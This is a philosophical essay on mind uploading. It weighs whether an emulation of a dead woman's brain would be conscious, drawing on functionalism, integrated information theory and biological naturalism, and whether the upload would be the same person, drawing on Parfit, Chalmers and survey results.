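Mogensen tries to avoid both sudden vanishing and fading. He imagines people gradually replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether it is still a bronze statue, but it has certainly not become a statue of anyone else. Similarly, if consciousness is a pattern of brain activity, then halfway through replacing the patient's brain it may be indeterminate whether his activity still counts as brain activity. It would then be indeterminate whether he has his original vivid experience, and he would definitely have no other. Since he never definitely sees pale pink, he is never a conscious person who mistakes pale pink for red.

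This reply requires borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers reject. It also has an awkward consequence if surgeons replace all the visual neurons before any others. We would expect the patient to lose his sight and keep his hearing, so he would be blind without noticing. Mogensen has to deny this, so he proposes that the neurons for hearing produce experience only as part of a pattern that covers the whole brain. Some theories of consciousness support that idea. His reply shows that someone who already believes in a biological theory can resist the argument, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept one.

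### From chips to software

Ana's upload would run on general-purpose computers rather than on a separate chip for each neuron. A processor might fetch one neuron's stored state, calculate the next state, write it to memory, and move on to another neuron. Even someone who accepts that a brain with chips in place of neurons would be conscious could doubt that this process has the same organisation.

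Chalmers extends the argument by replacing the neurons with tiny people who each do one neuron's job. They gradually take over each other's work, keeping written records of every neuron's state, until one person does everything. He argues that experience would remain as long as the causal organisation does, even if that organisation is now a system of marks on paper. The same reasoning applies if two chips start to share a processor, then four, and so on until one computer does all the work. Someone who thinks the chips are conscious but the software is not has to say where experience disappears, and must again choose between saying that it vanishes suddenly and saying that it fades unnoticed.

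A software emulation arguably preserves the brain's organisation, because its memory cells are physical and the number stored for one neuron affects the number that the computer later stores for another. But this influence passes through a shared processor that also handles every other neuron. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the causal connections in the hardware, can treat this difference as decisive. Chalmers's definition doesn't clearly require each component to have its own dedicated machinery, so extending the argument to software seems reasonable, though less secure than the argument about chips.

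Critics also point out that a simulated storm gets nobody wet. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers agrees but notes that a simulated computer really is a computer. Being a computer depends only on organisation, while wetness depends on the material. The storm comparison therefore can't show that simulated consciousness is unreal unless critics have another reason to think that consciousness depends on the material too.

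### What the upload's word is worth

A faithful emulation of Ana would reproduce the processes that produced her speech, so it would say it was conscious whether or not it was. When the upload says that her knee has stopped hurting, her sister will probably believe it, but a faithful emulation would be about equally likely to say this whether or not it was conscious, so the statement doesn't help to settle the question.

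The statement can still be evidence that the emulation is faithful. Suppose there is a 70% chance that faithful emulations are conscious, that unfaithful ones are not, and that Ana's upload has a 50% chance of being faithful. The chance that it is conscious is then 35%. Suppose the upload then describes, without prompting, how the knee used to feel on the stairs. If 90% of faithful emulations would do this but only 30% of unfaithful ones would, the chance that the upload is faithful rises to 75%, and the chance that it is conscious rises to 52.5%. More such remarks could bring the chance that it is conscious close to 70% but not above it.

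Bostrom and Shulman think a plausible theory of consciousness should help explain why people talk about it. If Ana complained about her knee because she was in pain, and the upload has everything in her brain's organisation that produced the complaints, it is natural to think it has the pain too. An opponent could reply that something other than pain produces the upload's complaints, as an electric motor can turn a car's wheels without burning petrol. That is possible, but the opponent needs a reason to think that pain would be lost, like the burning of petrol, rather than preserved, like the turning of the wheels.

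Schwitzgebel argues that we should distrust what chatbots say about themselves. Predators avoid viceroy butterflies because they have the markings of monarchs, which are toxic. Once we know this, we can't infer from the markings that a viceroy is toxic. Engineers train language models to imitate human text, so the models' fluency is similarly weak evidence of consciousness. A faithful copy of Ana's brain would not be a mimic in this sense. But if the operator filled gaps in the scan by adjusting the model until it sounded like Ana, the upload would be partly a mimic, and her sister would have less reason to trust what it says about itself.

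Chalmers expects that most people will stop doubting that uploads are conscious once they have friends and relatives with partly uploaded brains who behave normally. He may well be right about what people would believe. But the friends and relatives would behave the same way if their experience had faded, so their behaviour is little evidence that their experience is intact.

### Schneider's tests

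The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed two tests for consciousness in machines, which Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) examine in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*. In the AI Consciousness Test, which she developed with Edwin Turner, examiners question a machine that has no internet access and has learned very little about consciousness. They ask it about ideas such as swapping bodies or surviving the deletion of its program. If it grasps these ideas easily, the best explanation is supposed to be that it knows about consciousness from its own experience.

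The test would not work for a copied human. Ana spent 70 years in a religious community, so her upload would remember many conversations about the soul and the afterlife. The examiners would have to erase these memories first, and the result would no longer be a faithful emulation of Ana.

In Schneider's Chip Test, doctors temporarily suppress part of a living person's brain while a chip takes over its function, and the person checks whether the relevant experience is still there. If it is, the chip can support consciousness. But if the chip exactly reproduces the tissue's function, the person will report no change whatever happens to the experience. A report of no change therefore can't settle the question, though a report that colours had faded would probably reveal a bad chip. Ana's technicians could not get either report from a dead brain.

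Udell and Schwitzgebel think the people who want either test also have a reason to distrust its results. These people worry that a machine could seem conscious without having the right internal structure, and a machine that passes could be such a case. Udell and Schwitzgebel still regard the tests as progress, because some theorists with intermediate views might accept the results.

### Theories that favour emulations

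Several leading scientific theories explain consciousness by what the brain does with information. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work largely in isolation, and information becomes conscious when it is made widely available to them. A faithful emulation would spread information in the same way. If Ana's upload heard her sister's name, the name would become available to its simulated systems for speech, memory and planning, so on this theory the upload would hear it consciously. Mogensen notes that Stanislas Dehaene, a neuroscientist who defends the theory, sees "no reason" why simulating the relevant brain architecture would not produce artificial consciousness.

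According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the mind represents that state in a suitable way. In neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's version, part of the brain distinguishes genuine sensory signals from noise. In Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention. If these theories are correct, Ana's brain monitored itself in these ways, and a faithful copy would too. Bostrom and Shulman suspect that the correct theory is close to these or to global workspace theory.

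The neuroscientist Mark Solms also accepts computational functionalism, but he might not think that emulating a brain is enough for consciousness. According to Butlin and Lappas, he thinks a conscious machine would have to maintain itself and balance several distinct needs. Ana's upload could feel hungry and tired, but the operator would keep it running, so Solms might want the emulation to include a body it has to look after.

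Schwitzgebel points out that simple versions of these theories require surprisingly little for consciousness. A self-driving car might qualify if it had several input and output systems connected through a central hub. Theorists can exclude the car by adding requirements, such as a detailed understanding of other people's minds, but Ana's upload would still meet any functional requirement that her brain met. The theories therefore support consciousness in faithful emulations more securely than in other machines.

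However, researchers have tested these theories only on humans and other vertebrates such as monkeys. All these subjects had living brains, so the experiments can't show whether a global workspace or self-monitoring is enough for consciousness by itself or only when living tissue carries it out.

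## The case that an emulation would not be conscious

Someone can accept that Ana's upload would talk, remember and plan exactly as she did, and still doubt that it would feel anything. They then need to say what a computer leaves out when it reproduces a brain's processing. Some point to the physical powers of brain tissue, others to how the parts of the hardware causally affect one another, or to the processes that keep an organism alive. These differences matter in practice because a machine could have what one theory requires and lack what another requires.

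### Rules without understanding

Searle's best-known argument, from 1980, is about a person in a room who knows no Chinese. The person receives questions in Chinese, follows written instructions for putting characters together, and sends out answers that make sense to a Chinese reader. As Elamrani (2025) explains in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, the person never understands a word of the conversation. Searle concluded that a computer, too, can only follow instructions for handling symbols, so no understanding happens in software.

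A common reply to Searle is that the person in the room is only one part of the system. If the instructions described how to update every neuron in Ana's brain, the person following them would learn nothing about her knee, but no single neuron knew about it either. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, agree with Searle that a string of symbols doesn't understand anything just because an observer can interpret it. But if the whole room had the same internal organisation as a mind that does understand, they argue, Searle would have to say what was missing. That seems a fair demand, and he can't meet it by pointing out that the person in the room doesn't understand.

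Block imagined the population of China organised like a brain, and a robot whose head is full of tiny people doing the work of neurons. He found it implausible that either system would feel anything. Kanai and Ma reply that many such arrangements would not match a brain, for example because their parts interact too infrequently. If one did match, its strangeness would be no argument against its being conscious.

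The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a different problem, which is that any object seems to run any program if its states are labelled cleverly enough. A rock could then count as running Ana's emulation. Kanai and Ma rule this out by requiring that disturbing the system's states changes what it does next. A film of Ana's brain activity fails this test because altering one frame changes nothing in the following frames. A file containing her connectome fails because nothing is running. A running emulation might pass, depending on how its hardware works.

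### Storms and calculators

Searle also compared a simulated brain to a simulated storm, which doesn't get the computer wet. Chalmers replied that a simulated computer really is a computer. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, explain why the two cases differ. A simulation keeps the abstract relations between a thing's parts but discards the material. A hurricane is a mass of moving water and air, so a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane. A simulated calculator is still a calculator, because it gives 4 when someone types 2 + 2. By the same reasoning, digital currency is money, but a digital tikka masala is not a meal. A comment quoted in *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an emulated Atari console, which runs the original games.

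Chandaria and colleagues conclude that the storm comparison proves nothing either way, because it assumes that consciousness is like the storm. One of them, the neuroscientist Anil Seth, is a leading sceptic about conscious computers, so functionalists are not the only people who make this point.

Kanai and Ma add that the comparison is vague about where the wetness should appear. Simulated rain can't wet the computer, but it could cool the simulated skin of Ana's upload and make her run indoors. Whether she would feel cold depends on the original question of whether an emulation would be conscious.

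Much of what a brain does resembles calculation. A simulated stomach could not nourish anyone, but an emulated brain could really do Ana's accounts, or move a robot arm connected to it. The brain contributes to these activities mainly by sending the right signals at the right times, and a computer can do that too. It is harder to say whether experience is like this. We know that a simulated calculator really adds because we know that adding involves nothing beyond getting from the numbers to their sum. Nobody has a comparable account of toothache. The storm comparison therefore fails as an argument, but an emulation could still do everything Ana's brain did for her body without having her experiences. Anyone who denies that the emulation is conscious needs a theory of what the computer lacks to show that this is more than a bare possibility.

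### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory (IIT) by starting from experience and asking what physical systems would have to be like to support it. According to *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025), every experience exists for itself and is specific, unitary, definite and structured. Each of these features is supposed to have a physical counterpart. For example, Ana experienced her sister's face as one thing, not as two separate halves, so according to IIT the system behind the experience must also be a whole whose parts affect one another.

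The theory's measure, Φ (phi), is roughly how much of a system's influence on itself would disappear if it were split into parts in the least damaging way. If two switches each copy the other's last position, cutting the connection between them stops them from affecting each other, so the pair loses a great deal of its influence on itself. If each switch instead copies only its own last position, separating them changes nothing, so the pair's Φ is zero. A heap of sand also has a Φ of about zero.

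Wiring can greatly affect a network's Φ. Chandaria and colleagues show two networks of six on-off units each. The one in which influence flows mostly in one direction has a Φ of 0.48, while the one with many varied feedback loops has a Φ of 11,452. Φ is measured in "intrinsic bits", or ibits, which reflect how informative a particular change of state is, weighted by its probability. Ibits differ from the bits of computer storage, and the scores of independent systems can't be added up to get a score for the whole.

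### A computer that copies a network

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to small systems and to a basic computer that simulates them. In the example that Chandaria and colleagues describe, the computer simulates a network called PQRS, which has four units that are each either on or off and feed back into one another under fixed rules. From a given starting state, PQRS produces a stream of ones and zeros. The computer has 117 units that influence one another mostly in one direction, and it produces the same stream.

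PQRS has a Φ of 391.25 ibits, while the computer has a Φ of less than 6 ibits despite having about 29 times as many units. According to IIT, the two therefore cannot have the same experience, even though nobody could tell them apart by their output.

Findlay and colleagues argue that the result doesn't depend on what the simulated system does, and conclude that a computer could simulate human behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons in a brain, without having the experience. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, had already claimed that computers running faithful brain simulations "would experience next to nothing". *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) gives as the reason that the computer, as a physical object, would probably break down into many small parts rather than form one causal whole, whatever software it ran. This is an extrapolation from how computers work,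 because nobody can calculate Φ for anything close to the size of a brain.

The PQRS example is a weaker objection to functionalism than it looks because, as Chandaria and colleagues point out in a footnote, the network and the computer have the same input-output behaviour but different algorithms. Chalmers requires a copy to match the original's internal organisation, so he could agree that these two systems might differ in experience. But *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes pairs of systems that, as wholes, go through the same changes of state and yet differ in integrated information. IIT therefore still conflicts with functionalism.

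### Why the hardware might matter

Neuromorphic hardware has physical components that behave somewhat like neurons and influence each other directly, many at a time. An ordinary processor carries out instructions one after another, so even when a program is full of feedback loops, the hardware running it has a very different causal structure. On IIT, a neuromorphic machine could have a high Φ if its components were connected much as Ana's neurons were. *What we are is more than what we do* accepts that such a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Chandaria and colleagues say only that such designs seem more promising. A machine called neuromorphic might still not qualify, for instance if all its artificial neurons took turns on a few shared circuits.

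IIT therefore counts against only some kinds of upload. It allows for experience in the brain that Chalmers's surgeons build out of chips, but not in the same brain run as ordinary software. Suppose the operator starts Ana's upload on neuromorphic hardware, then one night moves it to a standard server to save money. If IIT is correct, the move ends her experience, even though the upload still remarks on her knee and asks after her sister the next morning.

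### Objections to the theory

Bostrom and Shulman reject IIT because it allows a system to have any amount of consciousness, regardless of its psychological abilities. It therefore fails their test that a theory should help explain why people talk about consciousness. If IIT is right, the upload on the standard server would describe her pain in the same words as before, although she would have almost no experience. If she can say the same words without being in pain, it is unclear why anyone should treat them as evidence of pain.

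A defender can answer that Ana's words really did come from the causal structure that was her pain, and that the server produces the same words by another route. That is coherent, but it makes the theory hard to test. The unfolding argument, which critics of IIT use, shows how hard. Kanai and Ma illustrate it with two on-off units, x and y, and an input, u:

x(t+1) = y(t)

y(t+1) = x(t) ⊕ u(t)

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and 0 otherwise. The units form a loop, because y affects x and x then affects y. Suppose an engineer instead builds a new pair of units for each time step, so that each pair affects the next and nothing feeds back. This chain produces the same output as the loop for any input up to a chosen length, but according to IIT, the chain is not conscious because it has no feedback.

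In principle, the loop in a system that reports experiences could also be replaced with a chain. Experimenters learn about experience mainly from what people say and do, and these would be identical in both systems. Hanson and Walker (2021), in *Formalizing falsification for theories of consciousness across computational hierarchies*, describe the argument as a concrete refutation of IIT. Kanai and Ma note that researchers could still tell the systems apart by intervening, since holding y fixed requires controlling one component in the loop, while the chain has a separate y for every step. This would show that the mechanisms differ, but not that the difference affects experience.

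*On the utility of toy models* proposes judging theories by how well they explain human consciousness, then applying the best one to machines. This is reasonable and probably the only way to make progress, so "refutation" seems too strong. But it means that nobody can confirm IIT's conclusion about computers by examining a computer.

A Reed–Solomon decoder is a simple circuit that corrects errors in data, such as those on a scratched disc. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that, according to IIT, a large enough version would be vastly more conscious than a human being. Tononi sent him a 14-page rebuttal whose title mentions "the conscious grid". Most people would take Aaronson's result as a reason to doubt the theory. The circuit has none of the abilities that go with consciousness in any known case, which is a stronger reason for doubt than the difficulty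 of imagining that it is conscious.

IIT's verdict on computers also depends on which units someone uses to calculate Φ. IIT's defenders usually use the hardware elements, but Kanai and Ma suggest that the proper units might be combinations of hardware variables, such as the stored states that correspond to Ana's neurons. IIT's exclusion rule allows a system to be conscious only at the one level of detail where it is most integrated. Without this rule, the emulated brain might be conscious at its own level, whatever the Φ of the circuits beneath it.

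### Life as the missing ingredient

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth argues that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doesn't appeal to a mysterious life force, and he allows that life might not have to be made of carbon. He presents his arguments as reasons to doubt that a machine could be conscious, and doesn't claim to show that it is impossible.

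One argument is about time. A digital computer applies a finite set of rules to symbols, and only the order of its steps affects the result. An operator could pause Ana's upload for a week between two steps without changing the calculation. Her brain could not stop like that, because its electrical fields and drifting neurotransmitters changed continuously and their exact timing mattered. A computer can approximate such processes but generally can't reproduce them exactly. Seth argues that if experience depends on these processes, computation may not be enough for it.

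He also lists metabolism, digestion and blood circulation among the functions that need a particular kind of material. His "beast machine" theory, as Chandaria and colleagues summarise it, connects these bodily functions to experience. The brain uses the senses to predict what is happening outside the body, and it similarly predicts the body's own state, including heart rate and blood sugar. On this view, consciousness is rooted in an organism's continuous effort to stay alive.

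*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) develops the point about self-maintenance by drawing on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that a living thing makes and repairs its own predictive model from within its own metabolism. Ana's neurons constantly rebuilt themselves from what she ate. The memory chips that store her upload do not rebuild themselves, and when one fails, a technician has to replace it.

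Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru offer another version, which Chandaria and colleagues also describe. Engineers design computers so that the software is separate from the details of the circuits. In a brain, they argue, activity at every scale, from the channels in a cell's membrane to rhythms across the whole brain, is so closely connected that a change at one scale alters the entire computation. If so, technicians could not copy Ana's brain at the level of neurons and ignore the smaller scales. Milinkovic and Aru allow, however, that other materials could support the same style of computation.

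### Replies to biological naturalism

Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. Rivers and the currents in an analogue radio, for example, also change continuously. Continuous change alone therefore can't explain why a brain is conscious, and an engineer could build it into a machine that isn't alive.

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks Seth's reliance on prediction is probably mistaken. So even people who agree that biology matters disagree about why. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, a post by Schwitzgebel, argues that it is not always clear which property computers lack, or why it should matter. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply to Seth, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered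 materials and questions whether anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

Every being we know to be conscious is alive, but each also has a nervous system and an evolutionary history, so we can't tell from these cases which of these features matters for consciousness. A patient whose heart, lungs and kidneys have failed can be awake while machines do the work of those organs. This suggests that a being can be conscious without maintaining its whole body. However, the patient's neurons are still alive, and a biological naturalist could say that the neurons are the part that matters.

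### Simulating the body as well

Kanai and Ma challenge biological naturalists to name what the biology contributes, and then to see whether a machine can do it too. If blood sugar matters because of its effect on neural activity, modellers can add a simulated body whose blood sugar rises and falls, and make the simulated neurons respond. They can add electrical fields and membrane channels in the same way. These additions require more computation, but they remove the objection.

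Continuous time is harder, because a digital computer always moves in steps. Kanai and Ma give a condition under which an approximation would be good enough:

difference in experience ≤ L × difference in organisation

Here L is a fixed number. If the condition holds, halving the discrepancy between Ana's brain and its emulation halves the largest possible difference in their experience. Brains are noisy, so it would be surprising if an error much smaller than the noise removed experience altogether. But nobody has shown that the condition holds. It would fail if continuity were essential to experience, because a process that runs in steps is not continuous, however small the steps are.

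Adding detail to an emulation would also not make it conscious if consciousness requires an organism that keeps itself alive. The operator could make simulated cells die when simulated sugar ran out, but the hardware would keep running, and the operator could end starvation by changing one line of code. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) rejects the suggestion that consuming energy gives a data centre a metabolism. It argues that an organism builds its own boundary from the bottom up, while hardware has no interest of its own in whether the program survives. On this view, the upload would need a machine that repaired and sustained itself. Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more life-like.

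*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) asks whether a broader definition of life could include any self-maintaining "informational individual". An upload that protected and repaired its own data might then count as alive, but that would not show whether it felt anything.

If Seth is right, the usual plan for a digital heaven is flawed, because freeing people from hunger, illness and death would also remove the struggle that experience grew out of. But nobody has explained why real self-maintenance should produce experience when an exact simulation of its effects on the brain would not. Until someone does, this seems the weakest part of the biological case.

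### If the uploads felt nothing

In one hypothetical future, nearly everyone moves into virtual towns over the course of a century, and the last people with living brains die. The uploads still marry, publish novels and report record levels of happiness. If the sceptics are right and the towns run on the wrong kind of machine, the uploads experience nothing, neither suffering nor enjoyment, and what people hoped to preserve by uploading has been lost.

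Chandaria and colleagues combine rival views by weighting each one by how likely it seems. For illustration, someone might give 70% to the view that the right computation is enough, 15% to IIT and 15% to the view that only living things are conscious. A faithful emulation would then have a 70% chance of being conscious on ordinary servers and an 85% chance on suitable neuromorphic hardware. If all the residents of a civilisation ran on the same kind of machine, probably all of them would be conscious or none would. The remaining 30% for ordinary servers is therefore a risk that the whole civilisation would feel nothing, not an estimate of the share of residents who would.

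The residents could not discover the mistake by introspection, for the same reason that an upload's claim to be conscious can't settle whether it is. Ana's upload would not notice that she lacked experience and struggle to tell her sister, because the program that reproduces her thoughts does not include that discovery.

Uploaded scientists would be no better placed than we are to tell whether emulations are conscious. Suppose one of them calculates that her server has almost no integrated information, which consciousness requires according to integrated information theory (IIT). She will probably conclude that IIT is false, on the grounds that she is obviously conscious and runs on that server. Her reasoning is sound if she is conscious, but the program would produce the same reasoning if she were not. Agreement from a million other uploads would add almost no evidence, because the same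 copying process would have produced it whether or not they were conscious.

Better evidence would have to come from studying living brains, which would become harder as fewer people had them. Long before then, people would feel pressure to stop worrying about whether uploads are conscious, because each upload that seemed contented would encourage friends and relatives to follow. Seth already lists the wish to live forever in a computer as one reason people are too ready to believe in conscious machines.

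The loss might be reversible. If IIT is correct and the records survive, someone could restore experience by running the same emulations on hardware with the right causal structure. If only living things can be conscious, someone would have to use the records to build something alive. But either would be expensive, and the residents would see no reason to pay for it.

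## Whether the upload is the person who was scanned

Suppose the sceptics are wrong and Ana's upload is conscious. She wakes in the virtual town, remembers growing up with her sister, and has no doubt that she is Ana, but she could still be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes a hypothetical machine that scans someone in one box and assembles a perfect duplicate in another. The person briefly loses consciousness, and then two people wake up in identical-looking boxes. Both remember climbing into the machine, but one of them has only just come into existence, and neither can tell which of them it is.

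Chalmers makes a similar point about twins. A molecule-for-molecule twin of Ana would have the same organisation as Ana and, by his principle, the same kind of experience. But if someone killed Ana, she would be dead even if the twin lived. So even if uploading preserves consciousness, it might not preserve the person.

The word "same" causes some of the confusion. As the philosopher Derek Parfit explains in *The unimportance of identity*, two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls. They are qualitatively identical but not numerically identical. Even if the upload were exactly like Ana in every way her sister could check, it would be a further question whether Ana and the upload are one person or two.

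### Body, soul and memory

Most philosophers who have written about personal identity since the early twentieth century think that some psychological relation makes a later person the same as an earlier one. The simplest proposal is memory, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, and as an old woman she remembers her legal career but nothing from her youth. If memory determines identity, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the old woman is not the student, which is impossible because if a = b and b = c, then a = c.

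Psychological theorists avoid this problem with two definitions. A later person is psychologically connected to Ana if that person's mental states depend, largely and in the right way, on Ana's. Memories and beliefs that she keeps are both connections of this kind. A later person is psychologically continuous with Ana if a chain of such connections links them, even if its two ends have little in common. The old woman is continuous with the student because the lawyer links them.

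For uploading, a lot depends on what "in the right way" means. The upload believes her sister hates flying because Ana believed it, but the belief reached her through a microscope and a data file. Sydney Shoemaker thought a person could move to another brain if someone copied all of that person's mental contents into it, but Peter Unger disagreed. So someone can accept a psychological theory and still think the upload is a new person.

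Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism and survives only as long as that organism does. If surgeons moved Ana's brain into another body, an animalist would say that the recipient had a new brain and that Ana had stayed behind with an empty head. Many people find this incredible, but animalists accept it, partly because in every real case where we think someone has survived, an organism has survived too. A related view ties the person to the brain, so Ana would go with her brain if surgeons moved it, but an upload made from a scan of it would not be her.

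If Ana is a soul, or a soul joined to a body, the upload is Ana only if it has her soul. Technicians couldn't check this, because the upload would speak the same way with or without it. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought it didn't matter which body or soul a person had, as long as the consciousness was the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, he held that if a person's little finger were cut off and his consciousness went with it, the person would go with the finger. By the same reasoning, Ana would seem to go with the upload if her consciousness did.

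Two further theories matter when there is more than one candidate for being Ana. A closest-continuer theory says she survives as whoever continues her most closely, if the relation is close enough. A non-branching theory says she survives as a person psychologically continuous with her only if there is exactly one such person. The table assumes that uploads are conscious. Its last two rows also assume that copying is an acceptable way to pass on a mind.

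| What makes someone Ana | The scan destroys her brain | The scan leaves her alive | Chips gradually replace her brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same organism | Ana dies | The living woman is Ana | Ana may survive while her body lives |
| Same brain | Ana dies | The living woman is Ana | Ana dies at some point |
| Same soul | Depends where the soul goes | Whoever has her soul is Ana | Depends whether the soul stays |
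| Continuity without branching | The upload is Ana | Neither is Ana | Ana survives |
| Closest continuer | The upload is Ana | The living woman is Ana | Ana survives |

An animalist could treat the chips as an artificial organ, like an artificial kidney. Ana would then die only when someone discarded the rest of her body.

In the original story, Ana dies before anyone scans her. Bostrom and Shulman think emulation can still be survival, much like regaining consciousness after a coma. The comparison assumes an answer to the disputed question, because a coma patient wakes up with the same brain.

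### Two copies of Ana

Suppose the operator runs Ana's file twice. Copy A takes a house by the harbour and copy B stays in the old bedroom. By evening they have different memories, and A has met neighbours whom B has never seen. If both were numerically identical to Ana, they would be identical to each other:

If A = Ana and B = Ana, then A = B.

But A and B are two people, so they can't both be Ana. Both came from the same file, so there is no good reason to pick one of them. A post on the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog argues that uploads are distinct because one could die while the others carried on. It compares uploading to the splitting of an early embryo into identical twins, which happens in about 1 in 200 cases. Neither twin is numerically identical to the embryo, although it would be odd to say that the embryo had simply died.

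The philosopher David Lewis suggested that there were two people all along. They shared one body and one set of thoughts until the copying separated them, as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac before they fork. This view is consistent, but it implies that two people signed Ana's consent form, and that a thousand people would have signed it if the operator had made a thousand copies. It is hard to believe that the number of people in Ana's kitchen when she was 70 could depend on what an operator did years later.

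More philosophers prefer the non-branching theory, on which neither copy is Ana. It avoids the contradiction but has a strange result. Ana survives if the operator starts only A, but not if the operator also starts B across town, even though starting B does nothing to A.

### Parfit's conclusion

Parfit accepted this result and concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. If A alone would give Ana everything she had hoped for, starting B as well takes none of it away. Nobody in the town is Ana when both copies are running, yet her prospects are about as good as before. So what she had reason to want was a future person who is psychologically connected or continuous with her, and she could have that without being identical to either copy.

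In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, an extract from his book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1987) describes a scanner that destroys a traveller's brain and body and sends the blueprint to Mars, where a machine builds a Replica. He argues that the traveller should regard this as about as good as ordinary survival, but he had trouble believing this himself. He admits that he finds it much more natural to mind that he will soon be gone. The Replica would be some consolation, but the prospect would seem to him nearly as bad as death.

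The thought is even more natural when the two lives overlap, as in his Branch-Line Case. Suppose a clinic scans Ana without harming her and starts the upload when she has a week to live, so that the two could talk by video. The upload would lack only a few days of Ana's memories, but few of us would tell Ana that she would lose almost nothing by dying.

Parfit's argument is strong against the idea that only strict identity could matter. It supports uploading less than it seems to, because it rests on the premise that a single successor would be good enough. In the standard example of branching, surgeons transplant the two halves of a brain into different heads, so both recipients have working tissue from the original. Someone could agree that this is as good as survival and still insist that some of the brain must keep working. To defend uploading, Parfit's followers also have to show that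 a data file can do what the tissue did.

### Chalmers's two arguments

Chalmers offers one argument for pessimism about destructive uploading and one for optimism. Applied to Ana, the pessimistic argument is:

1. If a scan leaves Ana alive, the upload is not Ana.
2. If the upload is not Ana in that case, it is not Ana when the scan destroys her brain.
3. So when the scan destroys her brain, the upload is not Ana.

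For the optimistic argument, he imagines surgeons replacing 1% of the brain with silicon each month for 100 months:

1. Ana survives each replacement.
2. If she survives each one, she survives all 100.
3. If she survives gradual replacement, she also survives instant replacement.
4. So she survives when technicians replace her whole brain at once.

The conclusions contradict each other, so at least one premise is false. A closest-continuer theorist would reject the second step of the pessimistic argument, because the upload has a living rival in one case and not in the other. On this view, Ana's survival depends on what happens to somebody else. If the upload lived in the town as Ana for ten years and doctors elsewhere then revived the preserved brain, the upload would stop being Ana without noticing anything. Chalmers thinks optimists do better to treat the first case as branching, so that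 Ana survives as both the woman and the upload, even though she is not identical to both.

A pessimist could answer the optimistic argument by saying that Ana dies gradually over the months. But the matter in our brains also changes over the years, so by the same reasoning ordinary life might be slowly killing us. Chalmers thinks it is better to reject the argument's third step. We naturally say that a ship survives when a shipwright replaces its planks one at a time, but that a copy built from scratch in another yard is a new ship. Whether the change passes through intermediate stages might matter for people too.

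Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a destructive upload. He is reasonably confident about gradual uploading, especially if the patient stays conscious throughout, because a single unbroken stream of consciousness is very good evidence of a single person. Ana cannot have an unbroken stream, since her brain stopped working years before the scan. Dreamless sleep also interrupts the stream every night, so the gap alone doesn't show that she is gone. But in even the fastest gradual procedure, new parts work alongside old ones, which cannot happen when a dead brain is scanned. The third step is therefore the weakest part of the case that the upload is Ana.

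### What philosophers and practitioners believe

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers, "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*). Of roughly 1,000 who answered, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards death, 27.5% chose survival, and 18.4% gave some other answer. The same survey asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, and opinion was much closer, with 40.1% for death and 35.2% for survival.

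The question about uploading doesn't say whether the emulation is conscious. Some philosophers may have answered "death" because they thought it wouldn't be. That could explain part of the difference from the teletransportation answers, since the teletransported traveller arrives with a living brain. The sample is also imperfect, because only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and many of them saw the uploading question only because they chose to answer extra ones.

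People who work on preserving humans for possible revival are much more hopeful. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) invited 46 of them to take a survey, and 22 replied between April and June 2025. Respondents imagined an optimal emulation being used to revive them or, if they had no interest in preservation, someone they knew. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards calling it revival with continuity of experience, five (23%) leaned against, and one was unsure.

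That sample is tiny and was drawn from conference speakers and the researchers' own networks, and several of the paper's authors run or work for preservation organisations. Still, some people in the field hope for physical repair of the brain instead, so people can work in it without believing in uploads. McKenzie and colleagues also cite a survey of cryonicists, people interested in having their bodies or brains frozen for revival, in which about half felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

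Surveying the uploads would not settle whether they are the people who were scanned. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic, while an emulation of a doubter would probably be distressed to learn what it was running on. If mostly enthusiasts signed up, nearly everyone in the town would report having survived.

### Rescue or replica

The people who built the town have saved Ana from death only if her upload is Ana. Otherwise they have made a replica, and she is as dead as she would have been without them. Ana was paying to be saved, so a replica would not be what she was paying for, even though her sister might be just as glad of its company.

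The philosopher Eric Steinhart defends a position between the two. In *Digital Afterlives* (2017), he says that the upload is only a copy and that the person scanned does not survive, yet "lives again" in it. He regards a person as a series of momentary stages, each of which passes information to the next. On this view nobody is strictly the same person they were five minutes ago, so there is no lasting identity for uploading to destroy.

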